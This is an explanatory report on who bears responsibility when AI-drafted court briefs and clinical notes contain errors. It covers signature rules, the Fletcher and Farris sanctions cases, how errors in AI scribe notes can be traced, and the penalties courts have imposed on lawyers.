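# Who is responsible for errors in documents written by professionals with AI

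## What a signature on an AI-assisted document promises

An AI-assisted professional document is a court brief, clinical note, police report or consultant's report that software drafts, wholly or in part, and a qualified person then signs. Such documents have become common. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI at work. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) mentions a large nonprofit health care organisation that has announced a note-drafting tool for 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

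Other people act on these documents. A judge rules on a brief, a second doctor prescribes based on the first doctor's note, and an insurer pays a bill. When the document is wrong, up to three parties may have to answer for it. The signer is the licensed or sworn professional whose signature puts the document into use. The deploying organisation is the law firm, hospital, police agency or company that chose the AI tool and set the conditions of its use. The tool maker is the company that built or sells the tool. One person can be both signer and deploying organisation, such as a lawyer in solo practice who opens a chatbot account.

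The error that has drawn the most attention is the hallucination, which is content that an AI system presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources, such as an invented court case or a physical examination that never took place. Lawyers sometimes use the word more loosely. Rodriguez quotes a federal court's definition that covers any output that is "nonsensical or altogether inaccurate", and counts citations to overruled cases among the signs of hallucination. Citing an overruled case is a mistake, but the case is real, and preventing that mistake takes a different remedy from preventing citations to invented cases.

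### From prompt to filing, from recording to chart

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first federal court decision about hallucinations in a legal filing. When the defendant asked the judge to dismiss the suit, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to draft their opposition. They did not realise that it could invent cases, and they filed the brief without looking up the citations. By Rodriguez's count, nine of the cited cases did not exist. The court imposed sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case, such as a fine) because the lawyers had not checked their citations and had tried to obscure where the fake ones came from.

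A brief that cites nonexistent cases wastes other people's time as soon as it is filed. Opposing lawyers search for the cases, and the judge has to work out what happened. Rodriguez adds that the lawyer's own client may lose the chance to put a credible argument before the court.

The tool maker contributes to the error first, by building and offering a system that can produce convincing citations to sources that do not exist. The law firm then decides which tools its lawyers may use, whether they also have a proper case database, and whether a colleague reads a draft before it goes out. Paying for a specialist product does not remove the risk, since Rodriguez warns that AI platforms for the legal industry can hallucinate too. The signer is the last person who can stop the error before it harms anyone else.

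An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from the recording. Physicians normally ask for the patient's consent before switching it on, according to Unutzer in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*. Kuhn (2026) describes the process in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound, and the device turns the signal into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software converts the numbers into a transcript, choosing one sequence of words where the audio might support several, and may also label who was speaking. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript and instructions about format. The clinician reads, edits and signs the note, which can then affect treatment and billing.

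Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it, so nothing after the microphone has access to the consultation itself. A doctor who doubts a sentence in the note can check it only against memory and, if the hospital or the vendor kept it, the recording, whereas a lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up a month later. Gerke and Simon point out that destroying recordings protects privacy but can leave physicians unable to identify errors if nobody validated the transcript first.

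The same three parties are involved here. The tool maker supplies the speech recognition and the language model. The hospital picks the product, writes the consent form, agrees with the vendor on how long to keep the audio, and decides what happens when a patient refuses. The clinician checks the result. Gerke and Simon write that in the first versions of these products, the recording, transcript and note typically went to an outside company for human review. Newer versions skip that step, so the clinician who signs the note is also the first person to read it.

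### What the signer certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in Richmond (2025), requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission. Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer who presents a paper, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies that its contents have proper support, to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Because "later advocating" counts, a colleague who never signed the brief but argues from it at a hearing makes the same promise.

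A lawyer's signature on a pleading used to promise less. Under the original rule of 1938, it certified that there was "good ground" for the pleading, and courts looked for subjective bad faith, so sanctions were rare for about forty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court amended the rule to require a reasonable inquiry, judged by an objective standard. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot would probably have kept the 1938 promise but may well have broken the present one, because sincere belief is no longer enough without checking. The *Mata* court added that a fake opinion is not existing law.

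A lawyer's signature on a brief does not promise that the brief is correct or that a human wrote it. Federal courts can treat a chatbot's draft much as they would treat a junior colleague's. In September 2026, however, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of AI laws. According to the state's announcement, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the package bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. If courts read the ban as broadly as the announcement describes it, a lawyer could break it with a brief that contains no errors.

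To be paid by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, hospitals must meet federal conditions, including one on medical records. The July 2021 text of eCFR's *Condition of participation* requires the person "responsible for providing or evaluating the service provided" to authenticate every entry, in written or electronic form. The same regulation requires the hospital to keep accurately written records and run a system for identifying their authors.

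Authenticating a document commits the signer to less than inquiring into it does. Unutzer reads the Medicare regulation as requiring the physician to review and sign, but the regulation's paragraph on entries does not mention review. Guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, fills part of the gap. The agency's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". A clinician who relies on a medical student's notes of a visit must review and verify them. A clinician who uses a scribe must sign the record, but the scribe need not, and the record need not identify who transcribed it. CMS revised the fact sheet in July 2025 and, as LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports, made clear that the clinician must also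 sign records that AI or dictation software transcribed.

A clinician who signs a note affirms that it adequately documents the care, according to *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims. The usual penalty, however, is for a missing signature, which may lead Medicare to refuse the claim. A signed note that describes an invented examination meets the signature requirement, even though the clinician has affirmed something false.

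Scholarly journals go further than courts or Medicare in explaining why the name on a document must belong to a person. Journal articles usually carry a byline instead of a signature. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires each person in the byline to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved.

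ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. This applies even if a chatbot wrote more of the text than any human author. Human authors are therefore responsible for everything the tool produced. They must also disclose that they used it and describe how, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that a journal may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. Medicare does not require a similar disclosure from doctors who use a scribe.

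An author's promise also differs from a lawyer's in timing, because the lawyer certifies an inquiry that is already over, while the author promises to be available later if a reader finds a problem.

### Answering, discipline and compensation

"Who is responsible?" can mean who must answer for the document and put it right, by explaining it to the judge, correcting the chart or retracting the article. It can also mean who faces punishment, either a court's sanction or discipline, which is action by a licensing body or a court against a professional's right to practise. Or it can mean who owes compensation to the person harmed.

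Correction, punishment and compensation each have a different test. Signers have a duty to correct a document if it is wrong and has their name on it. Whether they are punished depends mostly on how they behaved. Compensation is owed only if someone was harmed. In a US malpractice claim, Unutzer explains, the patient must typically show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury brought damage the law recognises. So a clinician must remove a hallucinated examination from the chart even if nobody relied on it, but owes no compensation if it caused no injury.

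Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites five invented cases, and the other side spends $6,000 of attorney time establishing that they do not exist. Under Rule 11, a party that wants sanctions must first notify the lawyer and allow 21 days for a correction, a period known as the safe harbor. If the lawyer withdraws the brief on the tenth day, the error has been corrected and the opponent can no longer seek sanctions. Because an opponent can recover fees under Rule 11 only through a successful motion for sanctions, the opponent bears the $6,000 cost despite having done nothing wrong.

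Rodriguez regards this as a defect and would take hallucinations out of the safe harbor. But the rule's drafters wanted to encourage quick withdrawal. Since 1993 they have limited sanctions to what will deter a repetition, and they did not design the rule to reimburse anyone. A lawyer who withdraws a brief may still face consequences. If a judge notices the fake cases first, the judge can order the lawyer to explain them, and withdrawing the brief after that gives no protection. Federal courts also have powers outside Rule 11, and a state bar can open its own inquiry.

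### Why the software has no share of its own

An AI system cannot take any of the blame for such an error in any of the three senses, though people often want to give it some. It owns nothing it could pay with and holds no licence that a bar or medical board could suspend. It can generate an apology or a corrected draft, but someone else has to file the correction and take responsibility for it. The committee of journal editors makes the same point about authorship.

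Defendants have still tried to blame the AI as a separate party. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a bill to forbid this kind of defence, cites the case and says the committee's staff knew of no defendant for whom the defence had worked.

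California passed the bill anyway, and it has been law since January 2026. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers the tool maker, a deploying organisation that adapts the product, and a signer who works with it. Business groups had objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about the AI, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The enacted section still allows a defendant to bring evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault "of any other person or entity". In practice, a hospital can blame the company that made its AI scribe, and the company can blame the hospital or the doctor, but none of them can plead that the scribe caused the harm autonomously.

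This is a legal choice that legislatures could change. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told a radio reporter, Kaste (2026), that the law could recognise AI systems tomorrow, if someone wanted it, as limited-purpose legal persons that sue, own shares and write cheques. He would not extend this to criminal liability, because today's models lack the capacities of a moral person. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws denying AI legal personhood. In an opinion piece for The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost criticises such laws for settling the matter permanently while the science of AI consciousness is still open, but he accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software.

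Even Solum's version would change less than it seems to. An AI system that owned shares could use them to pay damages, but someone would first have to give it the shares, most likely the company that made it or the one that uses it.

If a jury or an expert attributes 30 percent of an error to "the AI", that 30 percent has to be assigned to someone. The tool maker is responsible for whatever part reflects how it designed, trained or marketed the product. If the deploying organisation chose the product poorly or used it badly, that is its own fault and should not be attributed to "the AI". The tool maker may not pay the share assigned to it, because the injured person still has to prove every element of a claim against it. The committee's staff noted that the California section does not change that burden.

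## Tracing how an error got into the document

To divide responsibility for an error, someone must first work out how it got into the document. A false sentence in a brief may have come from the AI tool, an assistant who edited the draft, or an older filing that somebody copied, and who is responsible depends on which it was. A provenance record, which logs where each part of a document came from and who changed or approved it, would answer much of this. The judges in *Fletcher v. Experian* and *United States v. Farris*, two appeals from 2026, had no such record, so they relied on the briefs, the sources the lawyers cited, and the lawyers' own explanations.

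### Fletcher v. Experian

Robert Fletcher sued the credit reporting agency Experian and the lender Bridgecrest over a car loan he alleged someone else had taken out in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer had not done even a minimal investigation before suing, and ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay the defendants about $33,000 in legal fees. The lawyer and firm appealed to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which set the fee order aside in January 2026. By then, the appeals judges had found a new problem in the reply brief, which a different lawyer at the firm had signed.

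In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other misstatements in a brief. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to real court decisions and one to Bridgecrest's own brief. It also said that a court had reversed a sanctions award when the court had affirmed it, and that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, although Bridgecrest had.

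In December 2025 the court ordered the signer to show cause, meaning to explain why it should not sanction her, and asked whether and how she had verified the brief. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. She answered them on 12 January 2026, according to the court's clerk, Lyle Cayce (2026), in *What's New in the Clerk's Office?*

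The court then checked the six services she named. Google Scholar has no case summaries, so no faulty summary there could have misled her. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do publish summaries, but the court reviewed them for the cases in her brief and did not find the false quotations. Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, so if the quotations came from them, her description of them as free online case repositories was misleading. Two of her errors concerned the record of Fletcher's own case, which a bad summary of another case could not explain.

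When the court asked directly, the signer admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe this either. It found that she had used AI to draft much, if not all, of the brief and had failed to check the result. In February 2026 it ordered her to pay $2,500 to the court, and Elrod wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. The judges relied on their existing powers. The court had earlier declined to adopt a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its text.

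The court could sanction the signer once it had ruled out the innocent explanations, because she had to check her citations whichever tool she used. But it never established which product wrote the quotations, and anyone who wanted to hold a tool maker responsible would first have to prove which one did.

### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case in Kentucky and appealed against an increase in his sentence for playing a leadership role. His appeal went to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. His court-appointed lawyer filed two briefs, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) dates the main one to 21 October 2025. The first clue in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) was the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal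 research service.

The judges then found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the real sources it cited, which were the commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines and two of the court's own decisions. They searched for relevant authority with the same or similar wording and found none, so a mixed-up citation or a copying slip seemed unlikely. The brief also misdescribed both decisions. According to the brief, for example, the court had reversed a sentence increase in one of them, when the court had upheld it.

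In February 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to explain himself. He said that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he himself had then worked in the same file for six hours. He had followed the same process for the reply brief. The three quotations were still in the document after this work, and two of them also appeared in the reply. He admitted that the AI had produced them and that he had not adequately checked the draft.

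In April 2026 the court decided not to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and told its clerk to appoint a replacement to file new briefs. It also referred the matter to its chief judge to consider discipline, and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. The judges appreciated his candour and noted that this appeared to be his first such misconduct. Farris has to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

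Because the lawyer was candid, the court learned much more than the Fifth Circuit had, including which tool he had used, how his office had used it and which check he had skipped. It held that he fell short of his obligations by relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. The judges did not consider whether Thomson Reuters should also be held responsible for the quotations. Much of the account still rests on the lawyer's word, including the six hours. He typed into the same file that held the AI draft, so a reader of the finished brief cannot tell which sentences are his.

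### Questions to put to the signer

The two courts' questions would work for almost any signed document. In general terms, and starting with the Sixth Circuit's, they are:

1. Who wrote the document?
2. Did anyone use generative AI to draft it?
3. How did the signer check the citations?
4. Did anyone use generative AI for earlier documents in the same matter?
5. Can the signer supply a copy of every source, and explain each difference between the source and the document?
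6. When did the signer learn of the errors?
7. Exactly which source led to each false passage?
8. How did the document come to misstate facts from the case's own record?
9. If the signer blames a summary, how did that summary produce the false quotation?

The Fifth Circuit also asked the second and third questions. The requests for sources are the most useful, because a court can check the answers without trusting the signer. The date the signer learned of the errors helps in judging what she did afterwards, since Elrod wrote that a lawyer who discovers such mistakes should tell the court immediately.

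As far as the opinions show, neither court asked for the prompts, the AI's unedited first draft or the firm's rules on using AI. A court can judge the signer without them, but an investigator who also has to judge the firm or the tool maker should ask for them.

Courts may soon catch more errors at filing. Cayce's list of the Fifth Circuit's coming projects includes AI software that will compare a brief's claims about the record with the record itself. The software could flag a false claim like the one about the Rule 11 motion, but it would not show who or what wrote the claim.

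### The versions of a clinical note

In one simulated test that Kuhn cites, 70 percent of draft clinical notes contained at least one error. An AI scribe produces several versions between the conversation and the signed note, so a reviewer can trace an error to the step that produced the first version containing it.

| Version | What it suggests if the error first appears here | How long it usually lasts |
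|---|---|---|
| Audio | Someone misspoke, or nobody said the missing detail aloud | Weeks or months |
| Transcript | The software misheard a word or confused the speakers | Weeks or months |
| AI draft | The language model invented, dropped or changed something | Varies by hospital and vendor |
| Edited draft | A person made the change | Varies; it may survive only as the signed note |
| Signed note | Someone made a last change before signing | As long as the medical record |

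Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives the example of a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If the transcript contains the word "stop", the language model reversed the meaning when it wrote the draft. If the transcript contains "continue" and the audio does not, the speech recognition failed. The tool performs both steps, but a noisy room or a badly placed microphone, which the hospital and the doctor control, can also cause a mishearing.

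Researchers cannot separate these causes without the intermediate versions. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged consultations in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The two scribes they tested carried 55 and 60 percent of the errors into their notes. Because the team examined the final notes, not the transcripts, it could not systematically tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then discarded it.

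A mistake in the transcript does not prove that the transcript caused the mistake in the note. Kuhn cites a simulated comparison of five scribes in which only 19.5 percent of transcript errors reached the notes.

The audio and the transcript are the most useful versions for tracing an error, but they are usually the first to be deleted. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors follow no common standard for retention. The Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* gives retention periods of 14 days for UCLA Health and up to 90 days for Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. The scribe company Heidi lets customers choose a period between 1 and 90 days, according to its *Healthcare data storage and retention*. Commure's *Data retention policy* states that the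 company keeps audio, transcripts and notes for six years, even after a clinician deletes them from the account, so it is worth asking the vendor for copies as well as the hospital.

According to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post about an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, most or perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. The transcript is available while the note is being edited but is gone before a patient's lawyer would typically file a suit. The evidence of how common this is comes from conversations among colleagues, because hospitals have not published their policies.

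It is less clear whether the AI draft is kept. A physician quoted in the Oman Observer expects that raw AI notes will not stay on file long term. But the University of California, Irvine, kept its AI drafts and the final versions for more than ten months, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares them.

A patient who suspects an error should complain early, because the recording and transcript may be deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows deletion in England once a professional has signed off the summary. A request for access to the data pauses deletion, and a patient who disputes the data's accuracy can ask for a restriction that also prevents it. American patients have less leverage. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient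 AI recordings, court says* covers a case in which a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like a doctor's handwritten notes. A party to a malpractice case or complaint could still request any material that survives, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out, but its status relative to the formal record is unsettled.

### What the point of entry suggests about fault

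The signer let the error through regardless of its source, so tracing how it got into the document mainly helps to decide who else should answer for it.

Invented content is usually a reason to suspect the tool, and so its maker, but it can have other origins. Some notes contain standard sections about things that nobody discussed or did, which *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* calls "hallucinated compliance". The hospital may share the fault if it designed the template that includes those sections. An interpreter's omission can also lead to an apparent invention. In one of Rabotin and colleagues' scripted consultations, the doctor asked about black stools or bright-red blood, the interpreter translated only the part about blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had denied black stools. The patient, who never heard that question, would reasonably call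 this a hallucination, although the scribes had matched what the doctor asked with what the patient answered.

A false quotation from a real source suggests that the tool wrote the passage and the signer never opened the source. Elrod notes that AI errors in briefs now often take this form, which is harder to spot than a fake case. A single such quotation is weak evidence of AI use, since people also misremember wording or put quotation marks around a paraphrase. The evidence is much stronger when there are many, and when a search like the ones in *Fletcher* and *Farris* finds no innocent origin.

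The equivalent error in a clinical note is misreporting something a person did say. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. Where the clinician named the replacement out loud, a tool maker could not persuasively blame unclear speech by citing Kuhn's advice that clinicians state corrections explicitly.

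Omissions are the hardest errors to trace, because there is no false sentence to start from. They made up about three-quarters of the errors in the comparison of five scribes. The missing detail may have gone unsaid, the microphone may have missed it, the language model may have dropped it, or the clinician may have deleted it. The omission points to the tool only if the detail is in the transcript but not in the draft. The clinician may also have had a good reason to delete it. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often shortened or removed details of patients' social circumstances, possibly to keep notes manageable.

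If the note attributes one person's words to another, the most likely cause is the software that separates the voices. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's, or included a chemotherapy order for someone else that a nurse had come in to discuss. This points to the tool maker, but also to the hospital, which decides whether clinicians may use the scribe when several people are present, and to the clinician, who can pause the recording when a colleague walks in.

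If the signed note differs from the AI draft, the change probably came from the signer or someone else who edited the draft. Guo and colleagues compared drafts and final notes from 200 consultations word by word, and counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements by 73 clinicians. Such a comparison shows who changed a word but not which version was right. If the draft and the signed note give different doses, the clinician may have corrected the AI's mistake or made a new one. The team had no audio of the consultations, so it could not tell why clinicians made their edits.

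An error copied from an earlier record can be traced first to the author of that record and then to the person who reused it without checking. Cayce's examples include *Renteria v. Grieg Star*, in which an appeal brief cited a fake case, with the suspiciously tidy number 2023 WL 1234567, that the same party had already cited in the trial court. Readers can mistake such repetition for confirmation, because two notes that give the same wrong dose look like two separate observations. To find the origin, an investigator has to trace the earlier document as well, and if that document is a clinical note, the audio it was based on is probably no longer available.

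## Judging the signer: what courts have required of lawyers

US courts have now dealt with hundreds of lawyers whose filings contained hallucinated material, and the courts' orders show in some detail the consequences a lawyer can face for signing a document that contains errors.

### The duty to check

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but does not list the steps. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York said lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and "thereby confirm the existence and validity" of them, as quoted in Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from a company that sells legal data. Reading matters because looking up a citation in a database shows whether the case exists, but not whether it contains the quotation or decided what the brief claims.

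The duty is also personal. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama quoted a 1989 Supreme Court decision that describes the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable". A signer may ask a colleague to check a filing but is still responsible for it if the colleague does not.

Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, in which the parties argue over what evidence they must exchange, and the fake citations in *Johnson* were in two such motions. Judge Anna Manasco thought this omission was a drafting accident but would not extend the rule beyond its text. She instead used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or conduct that amounts to it. The same failure to check citations can therefore be harder or easier to punish depending on the kind of motion.

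Lawyers also owe duties under professional codes, which most US states base on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court or leave one uncorrected. The association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. According to Vaquill's summary, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's benefits and risks or get help from someone who does, and must carefully review any of its output they use in court. The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the amount needed depends on the tool and the task.

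The word "knowingly" limits Rule 3.3. A lawyer who never looked up a case does not know that it is fake, and Judge Manasco doubted that Alabama's version of the rule covered the lawyers in front of her. Once an opponent or a judge points out the problem, the lawyer does know, and being evasive about it breaches the rule. So the original mistake is mainly a failure of competence and inquiry, and the duty of candour applies most clearly to what the lawyer does afterwards.

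UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require lawyers to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This is more specific than Rule 11, under which a lawyer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry. A careful lawyer who overlooks one bad citation has still complied with Rule 11, but under Florida's rule that lawyer has verified something untrue.

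### Why "the AI did it" has failed as a defence

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 decision that Vaquill quotes, the federal appeals court for the western states wrote that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a document. In the court's view, the origin of a fake authority, human or software, is therefore usually beside the point. Blaming the software could help in a claim against the tool maker, but it does not answer the complaint against the signer, which is that nobody checked the authority.

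Lawyers have offered several excuses for errors made with AI. In *Mata*, a lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The judge found that he gave contradictory accounts of when and why he asked, and counted them as evidence of bad faith. A sincere question would not have helped much, because a system that invented a case cannot independently confirm it. The lawyer in *Farris* had used a product built for lawyers, but the judges said the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. In Colorado, a lawyer blamed a legal intern, then admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT. The state's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, and he had to serve 90 days of it.

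The law firm in *Johnson* made a better argument, that the fake cases had not misled anyone about the law because its corrected motions cited real cases for the same legal points. Manasco called this pure luck. She added that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion to skip the checking. That is a good reason not to reduce a penalty, but it would be a weaker reason not to reduce compensation. An opponent who spent hours searching for the fake cases lost those hours either way, but a client whose argument turned out to be sound lost less.

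### How many cases there are, and who files them

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The latest breakdown by country comes from data Vaquill downloaded on 12 October. Of the 2,184 cases listed then, 1,492, or 68 percent, were from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

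The number of new AI hallucination cases may have stopped growing. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and he thinks hallucinations are not a major problem given how few cases there are. Better models are a plausible cause, but the latest figures will probably rise, since a judge has to notice the error and write about it before Charlotin can find the decision. The count could also fall because errors are harder to spot, if lawyers now file fewer invented cases and more false quotations from real ones.

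The database cannot show how often lawyers file such errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It omits briefs that no one checked and briefs that lawyers withdrew during Rule 11's safe harbor before any judge heard of them. Calculating a rate would also require the number of accurate AI-assisted briefs, which nobody knows.

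The US share is weak evidence that American lawyers are more careless, because Charlotin can search US court records more easily than others. In Britain, a barrister's separate list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). An entry does not necessarily mean the lawyer was punished. Vaquill found that the data recorded a professional sanction for only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries. The rest include warnings and orders to explain.

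In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford used the database to study which lawyers get caught. She read the orders in 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the size of the 129 firms and government offices involved. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side had filed the document in 56 percent of cases and the defence in 31 percent. Only 34 of the orders identified an AI tool, and in 18 of those it was a version of ChatGPT.

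Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. As she notes, such practices also dominate the American legal profession, so the study does not establish that they make these errors more often. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or settle them quietly afterwards. Her explanation for the pattern is still plausible. Lawyers at small offices have heavy caseloads and little support staff, which makes the tools more attractive to them but leaves them less time to check the output.

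### What courts have imposed

| Case | What went wrong | Lawyers involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Six invented opinions; misleading explanations | One drafted, another signed | $5,000, shared by both lawyers and their firm; letters to the client and to judges falsely named as authors |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Eight invented cases; candid admission | Three signers | $3,000 and removal from the case for the drafter; $1,000 each for the others |
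| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Five false citations in two motions; prompt admission | Five names on the motions; one lawyer filed both | Reprimand, removal and referral to licensing bodies for three; nothing for two |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | 15 invented cases and 8 false quotations in three briefs; attempted cover-up | Lead lawyer, and local counsel who did not sign | $95,998.72 and $14,205.66; the clients lost their claims |
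| *Lexos v. Overstock* (Kansas, 2026) | Fabricated and misrepresented authorities | Five signers | $5,000, $3,000, $3,000 and $1,000; no fine for one |
| Ohio Supreme Court (November 2026) | Four invented cases, evasive answers, an unpaid penalty and neglect of other clients | One signer | $7,500 from a federal court in 2025; then indefinite suspension |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey* (England, 2025) | Five invented cases; an explanation the court rejected | Barrister and solicitor | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre; referral to regulators |

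*Mata* set the early pattern of a modest fine and some embarrassment, but the sanctions in *Johnson* were more severe. A partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added the results to a colleague's drafts without looking them up. The colleague corrected typing errors and filed both motions. The leader of their practice group glanced over one of them on a Sunday night, approved it within about fifteen minutes, and did not read the other. All three apologised, but Judge Manasco removed them from the case and ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

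She gave two main reasons for going beyond a fine. First, she argued that if fines deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. This is not conclusive, because AI use was spreading quickly and there might have been even more cases without the fines. Her second, stronger reason was that the client, an Alabama state agency, knew what had happened and kept the team's leader as its lawyer, so a small fine would have cost him almost nothing.

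In *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, the court imposed the largest penalty against US lawyers in Charlotin's database as of October. The plaintiffs' first brief cited two invented cases, and the next cited seven more. The defendants pointed out the first two in April 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that did not address them, then a reply brief that cited six more. He later deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that had depended on them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke described this as an attempted cover-up and called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

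Of the $110,204.38 total, $15,500 was fines. Clarke fined the lead lawyer $500 for each invented case, or $7,500, and $1,000 for each false quotation, or $8,000. The other $94,704.38 repaid the defendants' legal fees. Clarke assigned 85% of that to the lead lawyer and 15% to the local counsel, an Oregon lawyer. The lead lawyer needed local counsel because he himself was licensed only in California.

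The client may have been the one who used the AI. The defendants said she often represented herself and had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and her side offered no evidence to the contrary. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine a represented client for unsupported legal arguments, but Clarke found that the client shared responsibility and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The lead lawyer said in July 2026 that he had never used AI. Even if that is true, it does not excuse him, because he filed the briefs without checking them.

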